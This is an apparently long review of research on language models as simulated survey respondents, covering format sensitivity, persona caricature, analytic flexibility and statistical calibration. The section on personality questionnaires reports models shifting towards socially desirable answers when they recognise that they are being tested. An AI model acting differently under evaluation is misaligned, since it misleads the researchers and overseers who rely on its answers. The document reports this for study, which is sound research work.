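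Across the whole set, Mistral was the most gender-biased of the three models in multiple choice and the least biased in free text. This was partly because models avoided naming anyone more often when they could write freely. On the agreement scales, strongly stereotyped and strongly counter-stereotyped answers cancelled out, so the average bias looked close to zero.

The models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may answer more consistently. The formats also measure slightly different things. On a scale, a model can agree that both the boy and the girl are bad at maths, but in multiple choice it has to pick one. Even so, a company that wanted the least biased of these three models would have chosen a different one depending on the format.

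### Personality questionnaires

People tend to describe themselves as friendlier, calmer and more diligent than they are, especially when they know they are being assessed. This is called social desirability bias. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) tested models for it with a 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. They started a new conversation for each batch of items and varied the batch size, since twenty items make it obvious what the test is, while a single item gives little sign of it.

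When GPT-4 answered items in batches of 20 instead of one at a time, its scores on the four desirable traits rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points on a five-point scale, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift was 1.2 human standard deviations, so the same model could look average or unusually well adjusted depending on the batch size.

Two results support the explanation that the models responded to signs of a personality test. When Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test, a single item produced about the same shift as a batch of five. Several models could also identify the questionnaire from five items more than 90 percent of the time. Larger batches might also have changed the scores in other ways, for example because the model adjusted later answers to fit earlier ones.

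A tendency to agree with every item can explain only part of the shift towards desirable answers. If a model were only agreeing more in larger batches, rewriting every item to say the opposite should have pushed the scores in the undesirable direction, but the shift only shrank by about half. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference.

Ordinary reliability checks would not have revealed the problem, because answers to items about the same trait agreed closely and the questionnaire's internal consistency was well above the usual threshold.

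The models tested are now old, but the bias showed no sign of shrinking from older to newer ones. Going from 1 item to 10 moved Llama 2 by 0.18 human standard deviations and Llama 3 by 0.98, while GPT-3.5 moved by 0.48 and GPT-4 by 1.06. These comparisons don't cover later generations, whose developers have changed how they train the Assistant's character.

### Analytic flexibility

A simulation involves many choices besides how many items to put in one prompt, and researchers can often defend several options for each. This freedom is called analytic flexibility. It is a familiar problem in research with people, where trying several reasonable analyses and reporting the most striking one produces false findings. Cummins (2025) measured how much it affects results from silicon samples in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*.

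Cummins used data from 85 people who had answered two questionnaires. One measured belief in a just world, where people get what they deserve. The other measured gut feelings towards African-Americans compared with European-Americans. Cummins then had nine models answer for the same people. Four models had a setting for reasoning effort, which Cummins set to low or high, and the other five ran at four temperatures each, making 28 combinations of model and setting. Each prompt included either an extensive description of the person, only their age and gender, or no personal details. It presented the items all at once, one questionnaire at a time or one by one. With three levels of personal detail and three ways of presenting the items, there were 252 configurations.

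The real people's scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so different configurations would have supported opposite conclusions about how the two attitudes are related. The closest to the real value, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 with an extensive description and one item per prompt. Raising the temperature to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 changed it to 0.00.

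Some of this spread comes from the small sample. With 85 people, the human correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.05 and 0.45. When Cummins used one half of the people to predict the correlation in the other half, the typical error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the simulations. The simulations predicted the correlation about as well as a sample of 42 people, which is not good enough to estimate a correlation. But the most extreme simulated correlations were well outside the range that chance would normally produce in a sample of 85.

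No configuration was best on every measure. Cummins also checked how well each one ranked the 85 people and how closely it matched the distribution of their scores. Configurations that ranked people better on belief in a just world tended to be slightly worse at estimating the correlation between the two questionnaires. Configurations that closely matched the distribution of scores on one questionnaire did not reliably do so on the other.

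One plausible explanation is that these measures depend on different things. A model needs facts about people to rank them, and an extensive description did improve the rankings. But a model that uses the same facts, such as a person's politics, to answer both questionnaires may make the two sets of answers more strongly correlated than they are in real people. In Cummins's comparison with halves of the human sample, the seven configurations that best estimated the correlation included at most the person's age and gender. The best one included no personal details, so it cannot have been simulating those 85 people in particular.

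Cummins then returned to the test in which Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 predict one of a respondent's survey answers from the others. He repeated it for 500 of the respondents using 66 configurations, which covered four newer models and varied the settings, the style of the prompt and how much it revealed about the person. Thirteen configurations did not produce enough usable answers, mainly because models refused to guess someone's gender, age or race. For the rest, Cummins measured how strongly the answers were related to each other in the simulated data and correlated these strengths with those in the human data. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The correlation for the original GPT-3 data was 0.72, which was higher than most but not the highest.

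The best configuration in this second test used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5. With full personal details and the same temperature, GPT-3.5 had been worse than almost three quarters of the configurations at estimating the correlation between the two questionnaires. A configuration that worked in a published study may therefore fail on a researcher's new question.

Some conclusions hold across most reasonable choices of model and prompt. Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, varied the model, persona, question framing and other features of the prompt for three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies. Simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in the expected direction in 95 percent of cases on two questions and 83 percent on the third. The size of the difference was less reliable. On the questions that worked well, the simulated gap was 1.7 to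 2.2 times the human gap. On gun control, question framing explained 16 percent of the variation in answers and the choice of model only 6.5 percent, but the model mattered most on the other two questions, so a researcher can't know in advance which choice needs the most care.

### Reporting the spread

Cummins recommends that researchers decide, before running a simulation, what it is for, which human data will test it and what counts as success. They then list the defensible configurations, run them and report all the results in order of size, in a chart called a specification curve. Readers can see whether a conclusion holds across most configurations or only for those at one end of the curve.

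To report the results fairly for the question about monitoring remote workers, a researcher would say that agreement ranged from 18 to 62 percent across four formats and exceeded half in only one. Among the answers that took a side, agreement ranged from 28 to 62 percent, with a median of 44. The researcher should also give the share of answers that took no side, because it accounts for much of the difference between formats. Averaging the two orders of the two-option question gives 53 percent agreement, which corrects for order but still leaves out the free-text result. A researcher who wants to predict a yes-or-no vote has good reason to rely on the two-option format, provided they chose it before seeing the counts.

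Researchers who need a single configuration can choose it using half of their human data and test it on the other half. When Cummins did this with the 85 people, the best configuration's error in estimating the correlation was 0.003 in the first half and 0.381 in the second. With the 500 survey respondents, the chosen configuration's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. The method probably needs hundreds of people to work, and researchers who can recruit that many might prefer to survey them instead. For comparisons between two groups or messages, *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) proposes a significance test designed to give stable results across prompt wordings.

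### Comparison with people and newer models

Defenders of simulated participants can point out that people are sensitive to wording too. Survey researchers have documented order effects, framing effects and social desirability bias for decades, and they still run surveys. A perfect simulation of people would have to reproduce these effects. Some remedies, such as randomising the order of options and trying several wordings, also help with both people and models.

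A model may not react to a change in wording or format as people do. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite work on response biases in which nine models mostly failed to shift their answers the way people do, particularly after post-training based on human ratings. Models that did shift in the same direction as people also reacted to changes that make no significant difference to people. How the order of options affects people depends partly on whether they read or hear them, a distinction with no clear equivalent for a model that processes text. Merzlyakova and colleagues note that people often use the middle of a scale to express neutrality, but the models they tested gave opinions in one direction or the other even when the question gave no basis for one.

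The effects also differ in size between people and models. Order effects in human surveys are usually modest, according to *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, but Röttger and colleagues judged the models they tested to be much less stable than people. A survey question that researchers have refined for people over many years may therefore still work poorly with a model.

There is good evidence that newer models' answers change less when the response options are reordered, but the evidence for other choices is mixed. Rupprecht and colleagues found that larger models were generally more robust, although all of them remained sensitive to paraphrasing. Cummins found that newer models did not generally match human data better than older ones. Developers also update models, and Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt changed within months.

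Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, tested for contradictions that a researcher can detect without human data. They had models rate how harmful various claims were to particular groups, answering as men, as women and as the average person. The average person's rating should lie between the men's and the women's. Only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and wording passed when the threshold was 80 percent of claims. On claims about illegal immigration, GPT-4.1 passed at a threshold of 70 percent with one of four wordings for the average person and failed with the other three. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model, did not do markedly better. The test is hard to pass when a model gives men and women nearly the same rating, as GPT-5-mini did on abortion, because the average person's rating must then fall within a very narrow range.

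## What assigning a persona does to the answers

A persona, unlike the order of the answer options, should change a model's answers. A researcher who simulates retired farmers and students wants the two groups to disagree where real retired farmers and students do. It is hard to tell whether the differences the prompt produces match those between the real groups.

Researchers can isolate the effect of one characteristic by asking the same question with two prompts that differ only in that characteristic. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, did this for 57 characteristics and measured the change in log odds, the logarithm of the odds of one answer against the other. Suppose a model chooses a risky investment with probability 0.6 as a cautious person and 0.8 as a bold one. The odds rise from 1.5 to 4, so the log odds rise by 0.98.

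Zhou and colleagues found that such effects depend on the surrounding wording. They fitted a pattern of effects on some prompts and used it to predict the effects in reworded prompts. In all six models they tested, a pattern fitted to the new wording predicted those effects better. Changing only the examples in the prompt often worsened the original pattern's predictions less. A researcher who has checked a persona prompt against human answers should therefore check it again after rewriting it.

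### Forms of persona prompt

The same person can appear in a prompt in several ways. The examples below are invented.

| Form | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Label | "You are a Hispanic woman." |
| Demographic list | "Gender: female. Race: Hispanic. Age: 46. State: Texas." |
| Name | "You are Ms. Hernandez." |
| Backstory | "I grew up above my parents' bakery and left school at 17 to help run it…" |
| Life history | An interview of a few thousand words about childhood, work, family and beliefs |

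Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared the three short forms on five open models, combining each with three ways of assigning the role. The prompt could address the model directly ("You are…"), describe someone in the third person ("Think of…"), or present an interview in which the respondent has already stated her race and gender, and have the model continue as her.

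When the models described themselves as members of 15 groups, some words appeared far more often for one group than for White or male personas. "Resilience" was typical of Black personas and "heritage" of most non-White ones. Names and the interview format produced the fewest such words in all five models. The wording of the prompts also affected the language of the answers, although every prompt was in English. One OLMo model wrote 99 percent of its Hispanic self-descriptions in a language other than English when third-person prompts used a label such as "a Hispanic woman", but none when the interview format used the same labels.

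Less stereotyped prose did not always come with more accurate opinions. When prompts used names, the best model's answers to survey questions were an average distance of 0.14 from human answers, whichever way the prompt assigned the role. Using a label in the interview format reduced the distance to 0.12. Random answers scored 0.25, and two of the largest models did worse than that. Names can also mislead a model, as when one surname common among Black Americans led a model to portray a history enthusiast from Paris.

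### Answers that resemble an outsider's

A simulated participant may describe a group as outsiders imagine it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested this with 3,200 people in the United States and 16 identities based on race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability. For each identity, 100 members of the group answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as if they belonged to it, such as a White participant answering as a Black person. Four models, including GPT-4, also gave 100 answers per identity.

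Some of the open-ended questions asked what life is like for a member of the group, and others asked about political issues or whether a message was offensive. Wang and colleagues removed identity words such as "woman" and converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For each model answer, they found the nearest answer from a member and the nearest from an outsider. If the average distance were 0.26 for members and 0.20 for outsiders, the model's answers would be more like the outsiders' answers. They used five other measures, based on shared words, average distances and ratings of the answers.

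For the question of what life is like, four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Two political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were closer to those of outsiders in 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. Judgements of offensive messages showed no such pattern.

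When asked about immigration in the persona of a person with impaired vision, one model responded that it might "not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". A sighted person might imagine that blindness shapes someone's politics in this way.

Wang and colleagues attribute the resemblance to how people are identified in training text. A blind person who comments on immigration online seldom mentions being blind, so a model cannot connect the opinion with blind people. The phrase "a blind person" appears mostly in text about blind people, which sighted people may have written. Authors' names appear with their text more often, so giving a persona a name might work better than giving it a group label. Names often did work better for personas of Black men and women, though not in every model, and they helped less for White personas.

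The evidence for outsider resemblance is weaker than these counts suggest. The six measures use the same answers, so they are not independent tests. In many cases, members' and outsiders' answers did not differ significantly, which leaves little room for a model to resemble one more than the other. Some participants had also probably used a chatbot to write their answers. One researcher judged that 8 of the 100 imitations of women came from a language model and that none of the women's own answers did. For non-binary people, the figures were 6 imitations and 2 of their own answers. These answers stayed in the data, and even a few could distort a measure based on the nearest match.

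### Why models flatten groups

Wang and colleagues also found flattening, where a model portrays the members of a group as more alike than they are. This happened for nearly every identity, model and measure. When asked about life as a non-binary person, the models often described people ignoring their pronouns. Real participants disagreed about pronouns, and one used both "he" and "they". Simulated surveys show the same loss of variation. Flattening can do particular harm to groups that others already treat as uniform.

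Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which they say rewards the most likely text. This is only partly convincing, because pre-training rewards a model for matching the mix of answers rather than always choosing the most common one. The penalty for each token is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose 70 percent of a group's members write "yes" and 30 percent write "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61, compared with 1.39 for a model that gives it 0.99.

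The training text is a more plausible cause. Writing about a group tends to focus on what sets it apart, so a model could match that writing perfectly and still miss most of the variety among the group's members. Post-training probably adds to the problem. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, found that models trained on human ratings followed personas more closely but expressed a narrower range of views, with up to 58 percent less variety in meaning.

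### Caricature and unusual combinations

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed an early test for caricature. A persona's answers are caricature if they can be distinguished from those of an unspecified "person" and exaggerate the persona's typical features at the expense of the topic. The exaggeration score is 0 if the answers resemble an ordinary person discussing the topic, and 1 if they resemble the persona writing with no topic at all. For example, when GPT-4 wrote about computers and electronics as a non-binary person, it focused on identity.

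In simulated forum posts, exaggeration was highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. Broad topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific questions, so a precise question may reduce caricature. Posts with low exaggeration scores can still contain stereotypes. Posts by simulated women scored low, but when the prompt gave no topic, GPT-4 wrote a post in which a woman praised her new vacuum cleaner.

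Liu and colleagues tested incongruous personas, which pair a group with an opinion less common in that group, such as a liberal who wants higher military spending. Among Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative, 44.5 percent hold at least one of the ten beliefs most associated with the other side. Seven models wrote statements for each persona, and GPT-4 judged which side each statement supported.

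For political personas, 92.5 percent of the statements supported the assigned opinion when it was typical of the persona's group, and 75.9 percent did when it was not. Across politics, race and gender, the gap averaged 9.7 percentage points. The prompt stated the opinion outright, so the group label sometimes overrode an explicit instruction. In most survey simulations, the prompt gives no opinion on the question, so it does even less to steer the model away from the stereotype.

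More detailed personas have not solved these problems. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 characteristics each, including a low, neutral or high level of the Big Five personality traits. The models that followed the assigned levels most closely also exaggerated them. In Qwen3-32B, the high and low personas were 13.7 standard deviations apart on average.

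Xiao and colleagues compare this with differences between human groups, where a gap of 2 counts as huge. That comparison is too harsh, because those groups were not chosen for their personality. If human scores follow a bell curve, the top third and the bottom third on a trait are about 4 within-group standard deviations apart. Five of the eight models still far exceeded that gap.

Other characteristics had almost no effect. Gender appeared in 89 percent of the personas' self-introductions, but social class appeared in only 23 percent. On 131 moral scenarios, political ideology explained at most half a percent of the variation in answers. A persona can therefore produce caricatured answers in one task and barely change the answers in another. Most of these models were small or medium-sized, and none was a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the largest models may behave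 differently.

Most of this research concerns American identities. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) tested personas based on religion, gender and politics in Bangladesh. All the models did much worse than human respondents, and their answers received lower ratings for qualities such as credibility and empathy.

### Backstories, base models and fine-tuning

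One proposed remedy is to replace the list of characteristics with a life story. For *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024), Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues asked a model "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 first-person answers. The stories did not always mention age or income, so the researchers had the model answer demographic questions as each narrator and matched the narrators to real survey respondents. Across three Pew surveys, this brought the distributions of the model's answers up to 18 percent closer to the human ones than earlier methods had.

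*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) extended the stories into long interviews and used a second model to reject answers that contradicted earlier ones. It tested the personas on how Democrats and Republicans see each other. Real Democrats rated their own party 1.63 points higher than Republicans rated it. The Mistral-Small model produced a gap of 0.05 when given a demographic list and 1.02 when given the interviews. In another test, rejecting contradictory stories reduced the distance from human answers by 41 percent for Democrats and 54 percent for Republicans.

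The benefit of using interviews depended on the model. When asked whether each party would subvert democracy to win, Qwen2-72B did nearly as well with a demographic list as with the interviews. Using an adaptation of Park and colleagues' method for digital twins, GPT-4o came closer to the real gap in party ratings, at 1.26 points. But its personas gave such similar answers that the gap looked far more decisive than it is among real people.

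In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that more detailed personas can make a simulation worse. They started with age, sex, race and state from census data, then had models add more and more detail. In simulations of the 2024 presidential election, each addition moved the vote to the left, until the Democrats won every state. The detailed personas also preferred more environmentally friendly cars and chose *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

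The two sets of results are compatible because the personas' politics came from different sources. Li and colleagues let the model fill in details such as political affiliation, so the personas it wrote partly determined the election result. Kang and colleagues matched their narrators to real respondents on characteristics that included party. Researchers should therefore use human data for any characteristic that strongly affects the answers, and check the distribution of the other characteristics before running the survey.

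Moon et al. and Kang et al. also used base models, which they consider more varied than post-trained ones. Moon et al. found that post-trained models wrote short, evasive backstories, and they blame post-training for most of the faults that Kapania et al. found in simulated interviews. Zhou et al. offer some support for this view. The post-trained version of each model they compared responded more strongly to personas, but its answers could fit human surveys less well. Adjusting the temperature largely removed this disadvantage but did not correct errors in how groups ranked.

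Base models do not reliably follow an instruction to play a persona, and in long interviews they contradict themselves or drift into computer code. Kang and colleagues needed a post-trained model to catch these errors. Researchers also can't use a base model unless its developer makes it available.

Whether fine-tuning helps or hurts depends on the data. Xiao and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version fine-tuned on literary characters. The original model's personas covered 47 percent of the human range of personalities, but the fine-tuned model's covered only 16 percent, perhaps because fictional characters are a poor guide to how people fill in questionnaires. By contrast, Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned a model on real answers from experiments, and it became better at predicting people's answers. Real answers are the better training material for simulating respondents, although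 someone has to collect them first.

### The default assistant as a persona

A model without a persona prompt still answers as a particular character, usually the Assistant, and a prompt can change that character. This complicates personality tests of models. *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) gave several models five questionnaires and concluded that they probably have distinct personality traits, but the scores came from whichever character was answering.

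*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), by Serapio-García and colleagues, tested 18 models and showed that prompts could shape their answers to match chosen human personality profiles. Under certain prompts, some models' scores were also reliable and valid, especially those of larger and post-trained models. Given how the researchers established validity, these results seem to support a narrower conclusion than that the models have personalities of their own.

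To validate a questionnaire, researchers need many varied respondents to check whether people who score high on one measure of extraversion also score high on another. A single model is one respondent. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that Serapio-García and colleagues simulated varied respondents by assigning different demographic descriptions to a model. Their results are therefore good evidence that a questionnaire can tell apart the characters a model plays, but much weaker evidence that the model has a trait of its own.

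Researchers can fairly treat a model's default scores on such tests as a description of the Assistant, the character most users meet. The model returns to the Assistant when an assigned persona ends, much as an actor who fills in a questionnaire as Hamlet later answers as himself, and nobody concludes that the actor has no personality. But the developer chose the Assistant character and can train a different one into the same base model, so the scores need not describe anything the model's other characters share. The review also cites researchers who doubt that human traits apply meaningfully to language models at all.

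To find a trait of the model itself, researchers could look for what stays the same when the persona changes. The Llama model fine-tuned on literary characters chose the middle option in 84 percent of its answers across all 1,144 personas. That tendency is more likely to be a trait of the model than any one persona's extraversion score is.

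## When model answers can support conclusions about people

Comparing simulated participants with real ones shows how wrong a model was about questions people have already answered. But a simulation saves money only on questions they haven't answered yet, and for those the researcher has no human answers to compare it with. Hullman and colleagues distinguish three strategies for dealing with this problem, which differ in when people take part in the study.

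In validate-then-simulate, a researcher compares the model's answers with people's on some questions and, if they match well, uses the model alone on related questions. In simulate-then-validate, the researcher tries many ideas on the model and then tests the most promising on people. In statistical calibration, the researcher asks the model and a small sample of people the same question, then uses the people's answers to correct the model's.

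### Using a model alone after testing it

Researchers who first validate a model sometimes generalise far beyond what they tested. Hullman and colleagues cite one team that found human-like behaviour in models playing trust games and proposed using them to study human trust more broadly. Others want to simulate people from the past, or to give simulated respondents questionnaires that would be too exhausting for people.

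Generalising from one task to a similar one works fairly well with people. Anyone who can calculate (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, can also calculate (7/5)x + 31. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, cite a model that could reliably do the first but not the second. The temperature formula had probably appeared many times in its training text. Current models can do far harder mathematics, but the example shows why a model's success on one task may be a poor guide to its performance on the next.

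Ludwig and colleagues worked out when a researcher can use a model's answers in place of human ones without correction. Hullman and colleagues applied the result to simulated participants and reduced it to two conditions. The model must not have been trained on the material used to test it, and its errors must not change the quantity the researcher wants to estimate.

Ludwig and colleagues call the first condition "no training leakage". It rules out the memorisation that can inflate a model's score on published experiments. Researchers can meet it by using a model with public training data, or by testing only on material that appeared after training ended. Hullman and colleagues point out that the training data are secret for the largest commercial models, which tend to imitate people best.

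Manning and Horton (2025), whose method Hullman and colleagues describe, found a way around this condition for a limited set of questions. Suppose a researcher lists 900 versions of a money-sharing game, covering every combination of group size, starting money and number of rounds. People play 100 versions chosen at random. The researcher uses half of these to pick the best prompt and the other half to measure how well the model predicts people's choices with that prompt. Even if the model has memorised some of the games, a random sample should contain about the same share of memorised games as the full list. The measured accuracy is therefore a fair estimate for all 900 versions, but it can't be assumed to hold for games outside the list.

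### Errors that average to zero

Even a very accurate model can fail the other condition. Suppose a charity wants to know whether people over 50 give more than people under 50, and the two groups are the same size. The model's guesses are $2 too low for the younger group and $2 too high for the older one.

| | Under 50 | Over 50 | Overall average | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real donation | $20 | $24 | $22 | $4 |
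| Model's error | −$2 | +$2 | $0 | +$4 |
| Model's answer | $18 | $26 | $22 | $8 |

The overall average is exactly right, but the difference between the groups is twice its real size. The same answers would therefore be a valid substitute for human data in a study of average donations, but not in a study of how donations differ by age.

Hullman and colleagues give the general formula. If Z is 0 for the younger group and 1 for the older one, the estimated difference is the real difference plus Cov(Z, error)/Var(Z). The covariance, Cov, measures how far the error rises or falls with Z, and the variance, Var, measures how much Z varies. In this example the covariance is 1 and the variance is 1/4, so the bias is $4. If the model had overestimated everyone's donation by $10, the covariance would have been zero and the estimated difference between the groups would have been correct.

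In an experiment, Z is the treatment. Errors are likely to vary with Z, because models often exaggerate both treatment effects and differences between groups.

High accuracy on individual answers does not prevent biased estimates. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues (2024), which Hullman and colleagues describe, a model's yes-or-no labels were right 90 percent of the time. When the researchers used these labels in a regression, the bias was roughly 30 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

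A few errors can badly distort a comparison between groups. Suppose 50 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men support a proposal, and the model gets 10 people in each group wrong. If it changes 10 women's "yes" to "no" and 10 men's "no" to "yes", its totals are 40 women and 70 men in support. The model is right about 90 percent of the people, but it triples the gap between women and men from 10 percentage points to 30.

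A researcher can't confirm that the errors are harmless without human answers to the new question, and anyone who had enough of those would not need the simulation. Hullman and colleagues conclude that validate-then-simulate is unsuitable for confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis stated in advance. That seems right for estimates of how large something is. A researcher who only needs the direction of a very large difference could reasonably put more trust in a good record on similar questions, provided they are similar. The Verasight tests, in which errors ranged from 2.5 to 33 points depending on the question, suggest that such similarity is hard to judge.

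### Screening ideas before testing them on people

Gligorić's *Valid Survey Response Simulations* puts the cost of a four-week survey at $20,000, which is a good reason to try ideas on a model first. In simulate-then-validate, the conclusion is based on the human study, so the model's errors can waste the researcher's time but can't become findings.

Whether the screening reduces the testing needed depends on how well the model separates good ideas from bad ones. Suppose a health agency has 100 possible messages, of which 10 would work. The model selects 8 of those 10 and 36 of the other 90. Testing these 44 messages on people finds 8 that work, nearly double the 4 or 5 expected from testing 44 at random. If the model had instead selected 72 of the 90 bad messages, the agency would have to test 80 to find the same 8, which is no better than choosing at random. The simulations by Cui and colleagues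 had a high false positive rate, so this outcome is a real possibility.

Small effects are especially difficult to predict. Hullman and colleagues describe four simulated experiments, on subjects such as bargaining over a mug, in which the model predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects. The two failures were among the smaller effects, and social scientists mostly study small ones. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish their simulated rankings alongside the human results, which would show how useful the rankings are in each field. They also propose simulating published experiments to decide which most need replication with people.

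A researcher who screens ideas this way will not notice good ideas that the model rejects. In the example, two messages that work are never tested on people. That loss is acceptable if the rejected ideas are a random selection, but a model probably rejects ideas whose success would be surprising, and those may be the ones most worth testing.

### Correcting the model with a small human sample

Statistical calibration uses the model's answers in the final estimate and removes their bias. Suppose a library wants to know what share of its members would accept shorter weekday hours in exchange for opening on Sundays. It surveys 200 members chosen at random. A model uses membership records to answer for the same 200 people and for 10,000 other members.

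| | Would accept |
| --- | --- |
| Model's answers for the 10,000 | 62% |
| Model's answers for the 200 | 60% |
| The 200 people's own answers | 52% |

The calculation starts from the fact that each person's answer equals the model's answer plus the gap between the two. The average for all members must therefore equal the model's average plus the average gap. The large sample gives a precise estimate of the model's average, and the shared sample gives an estimate of the gap:

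calibrated average = 62 + (52 − 60) = 54 percent

The model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If its answers for the 10,000 had averaged 90 percent, its answers for a random 200 would have been about as inflated, and the correction would have removed the excess. Ludwig and colleagues found that without such a correction, changing the model or the prompt changed the size, sign and significance of the results in their applications to finance and political economy. Calibration removes much of the danger of this analytic flexibility because every prompt's corrected result is an estimate of the same human figure, so a bad prompt makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

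The precision depends on how many individual answers the model gets wrong. The standard error of the calibrated average is

√(variance of the model's answers / 10,000 + variance of the gap / 200)

The first term is tiny, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the 200 gaps. Each gap is −1 if the model answered "yes" and the person "no", +1 for the reverse, and 0 if they agreed. Suppose the model is wrong about 40 of the 200 people, or 20 percent, and its overall estimate is 8 points too high. Then it wrongly answered "yes" for 28 people and "no" for 12. The variance of the gap is 0.20 − 0.08², or about 0.194, and the standard error is 3.1 percentage points. The 200 human answers alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points, so adding the model's answers reduces it slightly.

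If the model is wrong about 80 of the 200 people, or 40 percent, the variance of the gap rises to about 0.394 and the standard error to 4.5 points. The library would have done better to ignore the model. The model's overall percentages are the same in both cases, so a researcher who compared only those could not tell whether using the model helped or hurt.

### Weighting the model's answers

Researchers can avoid this loss by giving the model's answers less weight when they are less accurate. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, do this with a method called prediction-powered inference (PPI). It starts from the human average and adjusts it:

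weighted average = 52 + λ × (62 − 60)

The model's answers are 2 points less favourable for the 200 surveyed members than for the other 10,000. The survey may have happened to reach a slightly unfavourable group, in which case the human average should go up a little. The weight, λ, determines how much of the 2-point difference to add to that average. At λ = 1 the result is the 54 percent calculated above, and at λ = 0 it is the human average.

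The best weight is the covariance between the model's answers and people's answers, divided by the variance of the model's answers and multiplied by N/(N + n). N is the number of extra model answers, and n is the number of people. Here N/(N + n) is 0.98.

| | Model wrong about 20% | Model wrong about 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard error, humans alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Standard error, full correction (λ = 1) | 3.1 | 4.5 |
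| Best weight | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Weighted average | 53.2% | 52.4% |
| Standard error, weighted | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Effective sample size | 312 | 208 |

The effective sample size is the number of people a study would need for the same precision without a model. With the weight, the inaccurate model no longer reduces precision, but it adds only as much as 8 more people would. The researcher has to estimate the weight from the same 200 people, so the guarantee that the model won't reduce precision holds only for reasonably large samples.

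Adding more model answers soon stops helping. However many there are, the effective sample size can't exceed n/(1 − ρ²), where n is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between the model's answers and theirs. With the better model, ρ is about 0.60, so even a million simulated members would raise the effective sample size from 200 to no more than 315. Doubling it to 400 would take a correlation of 0.71. The worse model's correlation is about 0.20, which is also the average Peng and colleagues found for digital twins across 164 outcomes.

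### What a mixed study gains

Broska and colleagues call a study that combines people and model predictions in this way a mixed-subjects design. They treat human answers as the gold standard and each prediction as an observation that may be informative. They also provide a calculation for dividing a budget between the two.

Whether model answers save money depends on their price as well as their quality. If each person costs $5 and each model answer costs one cent, the library spends $1,000 on people and $102 on the model, for a total of $1,102. Getting the same precision from people alone would have cost $1,560 if the library used the better model, but only $1,040 if it used the worse one, in which case it wasted $62.

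Gains in actual studies have been modest. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.35. Another team applied PPI to two large social surveys with 100 human answers each and gained up to 14 percent. A small percentage gain can still be worthwhile in a large study. At the library's prices, 1,275 more people would cost $6,375, while 110,000 model answers would cost $1,100.

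Better models should increase these gains, but people's own inconsistency limits how large they can get. Someone's view on one political issue also often does little to predict their view on another.

Calibration also depends on assumptions that a researcher can easily break:

- The people must come from the population that the study is about. If the library surveyed only members who visit on Saturdays, it would be correcting the model towards their opinion. Researchers can reweight such a sample, but only if they know how it differs from the membership.
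- The model must not have learned from the shared sample. If the library fine-tuned the model on the 200 answers, the model might match those people almost perfectly. The measured gap would shrink towards zero, and most of the bias would remain in the estimate. Choosing the prompt that best fits the same 200 people causes a milder version of this problem.
- The sample must be large enough to measure the gap. Like any survey, 200 people can be several points off by chance, and the correction will then be off too.

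Ludwig and colleagues describe a variant that predicts the model's error separately for different kinds of people or questions. If the model overestimates support by 12 points among parents and 4 points among everyone else, the researcher subtracts 12 points from the estimate for parents and 4 from the estimate for everyone else. This uses the human data more fully, but estimating several errors requires more people than estimating one, and Hullman and colleagues note that the result is free of bias only as the sample becomes very large.

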